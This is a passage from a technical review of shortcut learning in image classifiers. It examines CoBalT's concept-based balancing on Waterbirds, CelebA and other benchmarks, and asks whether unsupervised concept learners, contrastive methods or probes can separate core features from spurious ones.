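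It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the concepts. The figures for ordinary training come from earlier papers, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with better-tuned ordinary training. CoBalT's classifier trains for 300 epochs on Waterbirds with a low learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights, and such settings can greatly affect accuracy on the worst group. CoBalT also does better than balancing over the true groups, for which Yang and colleagues report 86.3% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA. Even perfect clusters would not explain this, since they would only reproduce the true groups. The reversed class ratios or the training settings may explain the difference. A comparison that changed only the sampling would separate these effects.

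A related method offers some evidence that concepts do more than change the sizes of the groups. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects a small subset of the training images that covers as many concepts as possible. On Waterbirds, birds on the mismatched background make up 18.8% of its subset, but less than 10% of the subsets that rival methods select. To test whether this larger share explains the improvement in worst-group accuracy, *Mind the Tail* also drew images at random in the same group proportions. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 52.3% for ordinary random selection to 63.7%, which was still below that of concept-based selection. With the proportions fixed, choosing difficult images gave only 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%, so it also mattered which images represented each group.

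### Two shortcuts at once, and natural photographs

UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, is difficult for methods that infer groups from a network's mistakes. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a network, then trains again with extra copies of the images that the first network misclassified. Yang and colleagues found that its result depended on how long the first network had trained. After one epoch, the final classifier lost 8.1 points of accuracy on cars with an unusual background and 13.3 points on cars beside an unusual object. After two epochs, it relied less on the object, losing 5.3 points, but more on the background, losing 23.3 points.

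CoBalT can assign an image to one cluster for its background and another for the object beside the car, so it can balance over both without identifying all eight groups. Two versions reached 80.0% and 76.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training and 75.2% for group DRO, which uses group labels.

Arefin and colleagues emphasise a three-point lead over SPARE on UrbanCars, where they list SPARE at 76.9%. That lead is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues say they calculate worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by subtracting the largest drop in accuracy for any group from the average accuracy. This gives the figure they report for Just Train Twice (95.9 − 40.1 = 55.8%), but for SPARE it would give 96.6 − 8.9 = 87.7%. On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report 91.6% for SPARE, while Arefin and colleagues list 89.8%. With the higher figure, SPARE is slightly ahead of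 CoBalT there, although SPARE uses group-labelled validation images to decide when to infer its groups.

The Biased Action Recognition dataset (BAR) contains photographs of six kinds of action, each usually shown in a typical setting. CoBalT reached 67.0% accuracy on it, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training and 63.0% for the best other method in the comparison.

The results on ImageNet-9 are weaker. The classifier trains on ordinary photographs, and the test images have replaced backgrounds.

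| Accuracy on ImageNet-9 | Ordinary training | CoBalT, inferred groups | CoBalT, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Background from the same class | 90.5% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Background from a random image | 79.2% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| Object without background | 88.5% | 90.0% | 90.1% |

CoBalT is slightly better than ordinary training on all the altered images. But the gap between same-class and random backgrounds, the usual measure of reliance on the background, only falls from 11.3 points to about 11. An earlier method called CIM also did better with random backgrounds, at 81.1%.

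The small dictionary may be part of the reason. Its eight entries in this experiment were too few to give each of the nine classes its own concept, let alone to represent their backgrounds separately. Natural photographs also contain many kinds of background, and none predicts a class as reliably as water does in Waterbirds. Balancing over a few broad concepts might therefore change little.

### The number of slots and the size of the dictionary

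On Waterbirds, Arefin and colleagues varied the number of slots from two to eight and the dictionary size from two to sixteen. More slots divided the images into smaller regions, and worst-group accuracy fell when there were too many. They suggest that a moderate number encourages broader, more meaningful concepts, and they use four slots on every dataset.

On CelebA they kept the four slots and changed only the dictionary.

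| Dictionary entries | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 74.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Average accuracy | 93.5% | 92.6% | 89.7% | 90.4% |

A dictionary of four entries is clearly too small, possibly because it fails coverage, the requirement that a single concept capture the shortcut. With so few entries, men and women with similar features may share the same concepts, which leaves the sampling with little to balance. Beyond eight entries, adding more no longer helps the worst group, and average accuracy is two to three points lower.

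These experiments measure worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and the Waterbirds experiments measure it on the test images. Someone with a new dataset and no group labels could not repeat the comparison to find a suitable number of slots or entries, and on CelebA the wrong choice of dictionary lowered worst-group accuracy by about 14 points.

### Spatial separation

Each slot summarises a region of the image, so CoBalT is best suited to images where the shortcut and the core feature occupy different regions. Arefin and colleagues acknowledge this as an implicit assumption. It fits Waterbirds, UrbanCars and BAR, where the shortcut is a setting or a separate object. But in coloured MNIST, the colour and the shape belong to the same digit. In CelebA, the slots pick out regions such as the nose, the eyes and the hair, and gender is not confined to any one of these. Arefin and colleagues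 suggest that this is why CoBalT has less of an advantage over other methods on these two datasets, and call for further investigation.

Even so, the improvement over ordinary training is large on both datasets. A shortcut that shares a region with the core feature can still dominate the slot's summary. If the dictionary sorts digits by colour rather than shape, each colour has its own cluster, and the sampling can give more weight to digits that rarely have that colour without needing a concept for the digit itself.

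CoBalT has difficulty when its dictionary sorts a region mainly by the core feature, or by a mixture of the core feature and the shortcut. An entry might then stand for "red seven" rather than "red". Such a cluster contains only one class, so there is no other class to balance it against. The CoBalT paper proposes learning several separate properties for each region, such as colour and shape, and using each as a concept.

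### Labels hidden in the encoder

CoBalT's concept learner uses no class labels from the dataset it is trained on. But on every dataset except coloured MNIST, its encoder starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The standard version of that network learned from more than a million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories, including dozens of kinds of birds and a few landscapes such as lakesides and seashores. The encoder can therefore distinguish many birds and surroundings before it sees a Waterbirds image.

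The encoder's earlier training on human labels limits what can be concluded from the results about learning concepts without supervision. The patches that belong to a bird may end up in one slot partly because the encoder learned from those labels to treat birds as a category. An encoder without such training might divide the image differently, which could change both the coverage of the shortcut and the quality of the bird concepts. The training doesn't make the comparison with rival methods unfair, since most of them start from the same network.

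The exception is Coloured MNIST, where the encoder is LeNet-5, a small network without ImageNet pretraining. CoBalT still raises worst-group accuracy there from zero to between 73.5% and 79.0%. However, colour is an especially simple feature, so this result may not carry over to photographs.

### Choosing a model without group labels

How the model is selected makes little difference to CoBalT on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, worst-group accuracy is 89.2% when the model is selected using inferred groups and 81.1% when it is selected by average accuracy. The composition of the validation sets probably explains why the two datasets differ. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) points out that Waterbirds is the only one of its four benchmarks in which group proportions differ between training and evaluation. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split almost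 evenly between the two backgrounds, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 600 of the 1,199 images (50%), compared with 95% of the training images. Selecting by average accuracy therefore already favours models that ignore the background.

Someone who collected bird photographs without group labels could not balance the validation set this way, so it would be as skewed as the training set. CelebA is closer to that situation. Blond men make up less than 1% of its training images and a similar share of its validation images, so a model can fail on them with almost no effect on average accuracy.

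Several other methods lose much more worst-group accuracy on CelebA than CoBalT does when they have no validation group labels. Just Train Twice falls from 81.5% to 40.6%, and Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network, falls from 77.2% to 24.4%. Both end up below ordinary training, which reaches 47.7%. CoBalT loses about seven points when the model is selected by average accuracy instead of human group labels, and nothing when it is selected by CoBalT's inferred groups. The inferred groups do not have to match the real ones for this purpose, as long as a model that fails on blond men also does badly on one of the inferred groups.

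The sampling and the inferred groups both depend on the concepts covering the shortcut. If no concept reflects it, the sampling does not weaken the shortcut, and accuracy on the inferred groups does not reveal this failure.

### Later methods without group labels

Since 2024, other methods have matched or exceeded CoBalT's results on Waterbirds without group labels, but the ones below score lower on CelebA.

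| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBalT, inferred groups (2024) | None | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| ExMap (2024) | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Evidential Alignment (2025) | None | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees (2026) | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| SCER (2025) | Training images | 91.2% | 91.4% |

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) introduce Evidential Alignment in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*. The method starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and adds an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. It then refits the last layer on half of the validation images, drawing equally from each class. Images the network classified correctly get full weight, while misclassified ones get a weight equal to the network's uncertainty about them. The method uses the other half to select the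 model with the highest accuracy on its worst class.

The balanced validation set of Waterbirds helps here even more than in model selection. Each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, so sampling the two classes equally also samples all four groups equally. Refitting the last layer on such data is almost what Kirichenko and colleagues did with group labels. ExMap, which clusters heatmaps, benefits from the same validation images. CelebA lacks this balance, and both methods are about five points behind CoBalT there. *ProME* (2026), which also trains without group labels, draws a related distinction in its experiments between competing methods that have no access to validation groups and those that also use these groups to fit the model.

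The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues infer groups from a network's mistakes. After the network is trained on the task as usual, the method splits each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified images and a "hard" branch of the rest, then trains a separate output for each branch. It can repeat the split, using accuracy on the inferred groups to determine when to stop. On Waterbirds, the hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. On the five-class version of coloured MNIST that Arefin and colleagues also used, worst-group accuracy was 72.9%, about the same as CoBalT's.

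Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced SCER in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Comparing it with CoBalT gives an idea of how much group labels still help. SCER uses the labels to compute each group's average representation, then penalises a classifier for relying on the differences between groups of the same class. Its result on CelebA is about two points better than CoBalT's, but the figures come from different papers with different training settings, so a gap of this size does not establish a ranking.

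Most of these methods, like CoBalT, have to find the shortcut before they can counter it. They differ in where they look. Garg and colleagues assume that the first network mostly follows the shortcut, so that its mistakes are mainly images in which the shortcut is misleading. They prove that, if the shortcut matches the class in a proportion ρ of the images and the network departs from the shortcut in a proportion ε, the share of such images among the mistakes is

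(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 72%, although such images make up only 5% of the data. If the network departs from the shortcut in 20% of images, the share falls to about 17%. The approach therefore works best when ordinary training fails badly. Yang and colleagues rely on a similar effect. They prove that in a simple two-layer network, a shortcut's influence on the output early in training grows in proportion to how much more often the shortcut occurs in one class than in the other.

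CoBalT learns concepts without class labels, so it can find a background whether or not a classifier would rely on it. But it can miss a shortcut that a classifier would readily use, such as a faint texture spread over the whole image, if the shortcut does not affect how the slots divide the image or which dictionary entries they match.

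## Whether a learner without labels could leave out only the shortcut

Unlike CoBalT, a concept bottleneck needs a learner that finds the bird but not the background. Which of the two to leave out depends on the task, so the images do not determine it.

### One set of images, two tasks

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which the training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A network trained to classify the birds tends to rely on the backgrounds, which are a shortcut. If the task is instead to classify the backgrounds, the images and numeric labels (0 and 1) stay the same, but the background is now the core feature.

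The same reasoning yields an argument against omission by a learner without labels.

1. A learner without labels computes its concepts from the images and its built-in choices, such as its architecture, training objective, augmentations and starting weights.
2. The same images can serve to name the bird or to name the habitat, and the core feature of each task is the shortcut of the other.
3. The learner's input is the same for both tasks, so it produces the same concepts.
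4. No set of concepts is sufficient and omits the shortcut for both tasks.

Any such learner therefore fails at one of the two tasks or at both.

The fourth premise follows from the definitions. If the concepts are sufficient for naming the habitat, some function of them recovers the background in every group. But omission in the bird task means that the concepts add no information about the background once the bird is known. Both conditions can hold only if the bird fully determines the background. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the birds in each class are on the mismatched background, so knowing the bird still leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the background. Concepts that are sufficient for naming the habitat remove nearly all of this uncertainty, so they do not omit the background.

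| What the concepts represent | Naming the bird | Naming the habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Bird only | Sufficient, omits the shortcut | Not sufficient, includes the shortcut |
| Background only | Not sufficient, includes the shortcut | Sufficient, omits the shortcut |
| Both | Sufficient, includes the shortcut | Sufficient, includes the shortcut |
| Neither | Not sufficient, omits the shortcut | Not sufficient, omits the shortcut |

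Class labels would provide some evidence about which task is intended. In the Waterbirds training set, labels for the bird and labels for the habitat differ on the 240 mismatched images. A learner without labels has the same images but nothing to indicate whether the task is to classify the bird or the habitat, and more images would not change this.

Coverage does not have this problem, because one concept for the bird and another for the background would be enough for both tasks. CoBalT could therefore use the same concepts for either task.

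### The reply that only one task matters

The argument does not rule out omission in the bird task. Someone who only wants to name birds doesn't mind if the same concepts are useless for naming habitats. The learner's built-in choices might happen to favour birds, which would produce the result in the first row of the table.

This reply is correct, but we then need a reason to expect the built-in choices to favour the core feature over the shortcut. A learner could favour concepts that are common, help to reconstruct the image, stay the same under augmentation, or distinguish one image from another.

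### Keeping the common concepts

Suppose a learner keeps every concept that occurs in at least a certain share of the images. The group counts for Waterbirds give these shares:

| Concept | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,682 | 76.8% |
| Land background | 3,554 | 74.1% |
| Water background | 1,241 | 25.9% |
| Waterbird | 1,113 | 23.2% |

Water backgrounds are slightly more common than waterbirds, so any threshold low enough to keep "waterbird" also keeps both backgrounds. A threshold between 74.1% and 76.8% would keep only "landbird", which is enough to tell the two classes apart. But finding this range requires knowing how common the backgrounds are, and the range would not exist if land backgrounds were slightly more common than landbirds.

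A learner is also unlikely to find a single concept for all landbirds. The bird photographs come from a collection of 200 species, with an average of about 24 training images per species, while there are only four kinds of background. Heads and wings appear in nearly every image, so their presence does not separate the classes. The concepts that do separate them may well be rarer than the backgrounds.

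CelebA has a similar problem. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, report that 2% of the men and 24% of the women have blond hair. These rates, together with the 1,387 blond men in the training set, imply that roughly 40% of its images show men and about 15% show people with blond hair. A threshold that kept "blond hair" would therefore also keep "man".

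### Keeping what helps reconstruction

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Training usually penalises the error at every pixel, which favours whatever fills most of the picture. If a bird covers a fifth of the image and the errors per pixel are similar, leaving out the background adds four times as much error as leaving out the bird. A uniform background such as open water has little detail, but storing a few numbers for its colour still reduces the error at many pixels.

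*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of reconstruction on images that show a handwritten digit on an unrelated photograph. A network was trained without labels, partly by filling in masked patches of the images. Classifiers trained on its representation recognised the digit in 88.3% of images and the object in the photograph in 46.5%. A network trained with labels for the photographs recognised the object in 56.7%. Reconstruction therefore preserved both features, which helps sufficiency but prevents the network from leaving out only the shortcut.

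Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation reconstruct a network's activations instead of pixels. According to Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, researchers typically assume that the function from activations to concepts is injective, meaning that different activations never give the same concepts. If so, the concepts contain exactly as much information as the activations. With *Z* for the activations,

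*I*(*C*; *S* | *A*) = *I*(*Z*; *S* | *A*),

so the concepts omit the shortcut only if the network had already omitted it. Networks trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds had not, as their dependence on the background shows. A real sparse autoencoder reconstructs imperfectly and may lose some information, but its objective penalises a loss according to its effect on the activations, whether or not it matters for the task.

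### What identifiability results guarantee

A set of concepts is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the concepts. Squires and Ravikumar treat a network's activations as generated by hidden concepts and ask when only one set of concepts could have produced them. Assuming the concepts are statistically independent is not enough to make them identifiable, because many sets of independent variables can produce the same activations.

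Sparsity can be enough to identify concepts without labels. Suppose the activations are *Z* = *Gc*, where *G* is a matrix with one column per concept and at most *s* entries of *c* are nonzero. If every set of 2*s* columns of *G* is linearly independent and the distribution of the concepts meets a mild condition, the activations determine the concepts up to order and scale.

This guarantee applies to every concept that helped to produce the activations. If "water" is one of them, a learner that meets the conditions will recover it. The guarantee therefore helps when the goal is to recover every concept, or to find shortcut concepts and delete them, but it works against a learner that is meant to leave them out.

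Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the condition on the columns, and Squires and Ravikumar note that different random seeds can give very different concepts from the same data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that checking whether a method has recovered the true concepts requires access to them. It therefore defines identifiability as getting the same concepts and concept values from one training run to the next. Recovering the true concepts requires this consistency, but it doesn't settle whether the learned concepts omit the shortcut, because a sparse autoencoder could find the water background in every run.

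*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) studies the differences between pairs of activations. Its guarantee for individual concepts requires that no two concepts always change together. The Waterbirds training set would meet this requirement for bird and background. Going by its group counts, about 32% of random pairs of images differ in both, and about 10% in only one. The images therefore contain evidence that the bird and the background are separate, but none about which one to discard.

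### Keeping what augmentation leaves unchanged

Like CoBalT's concept learner, many self-supervised methods train an encoder to give similar representations to augmented copies of an image, such as cropped or recoloured ones. This encourages the encoder to discard some features but not others. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves conditions under which the encoder discards exactly the features that the augmentations change.

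They model an image as *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*), where the content *c* is everything the augmentations leave alone and the style *s* is everything they may change. An altered copy is *x*′ = *f*(*c*, *s*′). The encoder *g* minimises

E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*)),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how widely the representations spread out. The first term makes the copies agree, and the second prevents the encoder from giving every image the same representation. The theorem concludes that *g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*) for some invertible function *h*, so the representation contains all of the content and nothing else. It has these conditions:

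- The function *f* is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- Content and style are continuous variables, and nearly every combination of them has positive probability density.
- The augmentations never change the content. Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it does, it can take any value in a region around its old one.
- The encoder is smooth, has exactly as many output dimensions as the content, and reaches the lowest possible value of the objective given unlimited data.

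The proof works because an encoder that used any of the style would give different outputs for the two copies, and one that dropped some of the content would give outputs with less entropy than possible.

Content and style may be correlated, as birds and backgrounds are. Suppose the augmentations change the background but not the bird. If the rest of the content, such as the lighting, gives no information about the background beyond what the bird gives, the representation is enough to name the bird and leaves out the shortcut. But if the augmentations don't change the kind of background, that kind is part of the content, and the same theorem guarantees that the representation includes it.

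Standard augmentations do not change the background of a bird photo from a lake to a forest. Flipping or recolouring the photo leaves the lake in place, and a small crop may contain the lake but not the bird. Pasting in a new background would make the change, but someone first has to decide that the bird should stay. If the task were naming habitats, the right augmentation would replace the bird instead. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines content and style, and that using human knowledge to design augmentations is arguably a weak form of supervision.

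They tested this on computer-generated images of seven kinds of objects, in which they knew every property. In the table, *R*² is the share of the variation in background hue that can be predicted from the representation. The last two rows show the results of changing the properties and rendering a new image, instead of altering the finished one.

| Difference between the copies | Accuracy on object class | *R*² for background hue |
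|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.02 |
| New positions, rendered again | 100% | 0.97 |
| New hues, rendered again | 100% | 0.00 |

With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background hue but lost the object class, which could be predicted with only 14% accuracy, the same as guessing among seven classes. Cropping doesn't change what kind of object is in the scene, so in theory the class should have been part of the content. When the researchers instead changed the positions and rendered the scene again, the encoder kept both, as the theorem predicts. Cropping a finished image evidently doesn't fit the theorem's model of augmentation well enough.

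When colour distortion was added to the small crops, the class was perfectly readable and almost no background hue remained, which is close to the ideal result. But this worked because the unwanted property was a colour. Lakes and bamboo forests also differ in texture and layout, which colour distortion leaves largely intact.

In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the representation still predicted style with an *R*² of 0.37 when content and style were independent but the variables within each set were correlated. An exact solution would have given zero. When style also depended on content, *R*² rose to 0.80, but part of this is unavoidable because content then predicts style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also found that an encoder with too many output dimensions uses the extra ones for style, while one with too few loses content. Someone without labels has no direct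 way to know the right number of dimensions.

### Keeping what tells images apart

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise which of many images is an altered copy of a given one. If any one of several features is enough for this task, the encoder may use some and discard the rest, which is called feature suppression. In principle, it could discard the shortcut and keep the core feature.

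In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define a feature as suppressed if the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. They prove that the usual contrastive loss does not determine which features the encoder suppresses when the features are independent and uniformly distributed on a sphere. For any such feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that separates all its values, and both reach the lowest possible loss when the number of comparison images is very large.

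The proof constructs such an encoder for each feature *k*. The encoder outputs only the value of *k*, so it suppresses every other feature. It gives the same output for both copies of an image, and its outputs are spread evenly over the sphere. The loss depends only on these two properties, so an encoder that kept only the bird and one that kept only the background would have equally low losses in this idealised setting.

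In practice, the difficulty of the training task affects which features an encoder represents well. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images that vary across ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse. They also trained seven encoders on photographs of objects overlaid with nine copies of a handwritten digit. Here a lower loss was associated with better recognition of the digit and worse recognition of the object. When the contrastive task was too easy, classifiers recognised the objects less well with the trained encoder than with the same encoder before training.

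Making the contrastive task harder had the opposite effect, improving the representation of shape and texture but worsening that of colour. The same method can therefore suppress different features of the same images, depending on its settings. Without labels for at least some images, nobody can tell which setting suits the intended task.

Robinson and colleagues also describe a way to choose which feature is suppressed. They prove that if the images in each comparison share a value of a feature, an optimal encoder suppresses that feature. To suppress the background in Waterbirds, the learner would compare images with water backgrounds only with each other, and likewise for land. Zhu and colleagues discuss this approach as conditional sampling and note that it needs labels for the attribute to be removed, which are usually missing in self-supervised learning.

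### When the core feature is the one suppressed

Suppression can remove the wrong feature. In the dataset of Li and colleagues, each image shows a digit on an unrelated photograph. With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and no reconstruction loss, classifiers trained on the representation recognised the digit in only 14.9% of images (chance is about 10%) and the object in the photograph in 47.3%. If the task is to read digits, the learner has discarded most of the core feature and kept the background.

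Robinson and colleagues also placed digits on photographs, but their encoders favoured the digits. This may be because the researchers pasted nine copies of the digit onto each photograph, which made it easy to detect almost anywhere in the image. Such details may determine which feature the encoder suppresses.

A larger representation does not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues increased its size from 512 to 1,024 dimensions, accuracy on the digits stayed at about 16%. They prove that the best solution for a small representation, which has to discard information, generally remains a local minimum or a saddle point when the representation has more dimensions. That solution's loss can also be very close to the lowest possible, so moving away from it would reduce the loss very little.

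Suppression can also be partial. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) pasted four copies of a digit onto small CIFAR-10 photographs. With standard augmentations, accuracy on the photographs was 58.8%, compared with 86.2% without the digits. Accuracy on the digits was 86.7%. The representation had thus lost some of the information about the photograph and kept most of the information about the digit, so it satisfied neither sufficiency nor omission, whichever feature was core.

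Tamkin and colleagues then used a second network to create augmentations that made the contrastive task as hard as possible. This network learned, without labels, to obscure the digits in some of the copies. Accuracy rose to 69.3% on the photographs and 94.3% on the digits. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, adding noise to the easiest feature can help the model learn the others faster. Methods like this reduce suppression by preserving more features, which makes sufficiency more likely but omission less likely.

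### Self-supervised learning on correlated data

In these experiments, the competing features were unrelated, whereas a shortcut is correlated with the core feature. Zhu and colleagues studied the correlated case with a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images in each class have the same type of visual corruption. They trained encoders without labels, then trained a linear classifier on the fixed representation to recognise the objects, and tested it on images with random corruptions.

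| Training images with the usual corruption for their class | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% | 37.7% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 13.5% |
| DINO | 52.8% | 42.4% | 36.1% | 30.3% |

All four self-supervised methods did worse as the correlation grew, but accuracy alone does not show why. The representation may have contained too little information about the object, or the linear classifier may have relied on the corruption despite having enough, since it learned from the same skewed images as the encoder.

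Zhu and colleagues also found that the encoder learned to give similar representations to two copies of the same image sooner when the image had the usual corruption for its class. They used this difference in speed to sample the slower images more often, without labels. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.0% at the weakest correlation and from 23.0% to 24.2% at the strongest. This sampling makes the rare combinations more common but does not indicate which feature is core, because a waterbird on land is an exception whether the task is to name the bird or the habitat.

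### Letting the class labels shape the concepts

Learning the concepts together with the task gives the learner access to the labels, which can remove features unrelated to them. When Li and colleagues trained a network to read digits using labels, classifiers could recognise the background object from the network's representation in only 11.4% of images, barely better than guessing. But the background in their dataset was unrelated to the digit.

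A shortcut, by contrast, helps to predict the label. In the Waterbirds training set, predicting the class takes about 0.78 bits of information per image, and the background alone supplies about 0.54 bits. The background would add nothing if the learner already had a perfect concept for the type of bird, but it does add information when that concept is imperfect. The table shows the results for a concept that identifies the type of bird correctly in 90% of images in every group, using the classifier with the highest training accuracy for each set of concepts.

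| Concepts | Training accuracy | Accuracy for waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 95.0% | 0% |
| Bird and background | 96.2% | 0% |

Adding the background raises training accuracy by six points, so training on the class labels favours including it. But the resulting classifier gets every waterbird on land wrong. Landbirds are so common on land that even when the bird concept indicates a waterbird there, the bird is more likely to be a landbird.

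Sinha and Zhang likewise conclude that concepts learned flexibly with the task amplify the problems of ordinary training, including spurious correlations. In the dashboard-camera study, adding a contrastive objective as weak supervision somewhat reduced this problem. Other researchers cited by Sinha and Zhang specified in advance how the concepts should be causally related. Both methods add information that the class labels do not contain.

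### Specifying what the task is about

Liu and colleagues propose supplying the missing information as a superclass, a single word such as "bird" that covers all the classes. Their theoretical analysis uses a linear model in which the label depends on one of two features that are strongly correlated in training but not in testing. A learner that knows which feature generates the label gets lower error by dropping the other, but one that doesn't know, and has enough training data, minimizes its worst-case error by using both.

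The SupER method gives the name of the superclass to CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and CLIP highlights the parts of each image that match it. SupER uses those parts to divide its own representation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, and its final classifier uses only the relevant one. It needs class labels but no group labels.

Liu and colleagues tested SupER on a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training and 56.5% for group DRO. Ordinary training with the backgrounds removed gave 83.0%. On the usual version of Waterbirds, SupER reached 84.4%, about 20 points more than ordinary training but less than the best methods with group labels. On six versions of Spawrious, where the task is to tell dog breeds apart, replacing the word "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group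 accuracy by an average of 4.8 points.

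## Measuring whether learned concepts contain the shortcut

A learner without labels has no general reason to drop the shortcut and keep the core feature, but a particular set of concepts might still do so. Researchers check this with five main tests:

- Probing: train a classifier to predict the shortcut from the concept values.
- Mask overlap: find the image patches that activate a concept most, and measure how much of them is background.
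- Direction: compare a concept's direction in the network's activations with a direction known to represent the shortcut.
- Correlation: compare a concept's activity with human annotations of the shortcut.
- Suppression: remove a concept and see how the classifier's accuracy changes.

Suppression tests whether a classifier relies on a concept. The other tests examine only what the concepts contain.

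### Probes on correlated data

A probe can predict the shortcut from a concept that does not contain it. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe given a concept that contains only the type of bird can predict the background of 95% of the images, because bird type and background are correlated. If half the birds of each class were on each background, the best probe for this concept would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

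| What the concepts contain | Best probe, Waterbirds training images | Best probe, balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Bird type only | 95% | 50% |
| Background, with or without bird type | 100% | 100% |
| Neither | 74% | 50% |

On the correlated images, concepts that leave out the background score 95%, only five points below concepts that contain it perfectly. A slightly noisy background concept could score below 95%. On balanced images, the difference between leaving out the background and containing it perfectly is 50 points.

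Testing within one class removes the influence of the class, but the backgrounds are still imbalanced. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set, 1,057 are on water, so a probe that always predicts "water" is right for 95% of them without using any concept. Researchers therefore have to compare a probe's accuracy with 95%, or give both backgrounds equal weight.

The probe itself must also be trained on balanced images. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task by training networks to predict the background, which made the bird the shortcut. The networks predicted the background accurately when the image had no bird, but did poorly when bird and background conflicted. A probe trained on images in which bird and background are correlated can fail in the same way, making the concepts seem to contain less information about the background than they do.

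This can happen even if the background is easy to read. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe may use the core feature even when the shortcut's own features predict the shortcut perfectly. The proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. A second coordinate is positive for water and negative for land, with a size of 1 when bird and background match and 2 when they don't. A probe that uses only the second coordinate separates water from land with a margin of 1. A second probe that also gives the bird half as much weight as the background has a margin of about 1.34, so maximising the margin selects the second probe.

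Linear classifiers on fixed representations can also test sufficiency. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) does this for three encoders, including DINOv2, which learned without labels. It estimates the highest worst-group accuracy a linear classifier could reach by training and evaluating classifiers on different parts of the Waterbirds test set, where the backgrounds are balanced. It also warns that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, can find drastically different linear classifiers, some with higher worst-group accuracy, so the results from a single trained probe may be incomplete.

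### Tests of single concepts

Mask overlap works when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image and someone has outlined the core feature, as in Waterbirds. The share of background in a concept's top patches needs to be compared with the share in an average patch, which may also be mostly background. Looking only at top patches can also miss weaker responses. A concept that is most active on webbed feet could still be slightly more active on water than on land.

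The usual measure for directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A high similarity between a concept's direction and the shortcut's does not mean the concept represents only the shortcut. If the directions for "red" and "seven" are perpendicular, a concept halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 with each.

Delzer and Bender explain that researchers should estimate the shortcut's direction from images of a single class, because otherwise the estimate mixes the shortcut with the core features. One common estimate is the difference between the average activations on images with and without the shortcut. If a representation contains only the type of bird, this difference points in the bird direction when computed across the whole Waterbirds training set, but is zero within either class.

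Correlation with annotations has the same weakness as probing. The Matthews correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 or −1 if one determines the other. Even a concept for waterbirds that ignores the background has a coefficient of 0.87 with water backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set, but 0 in balanced data.

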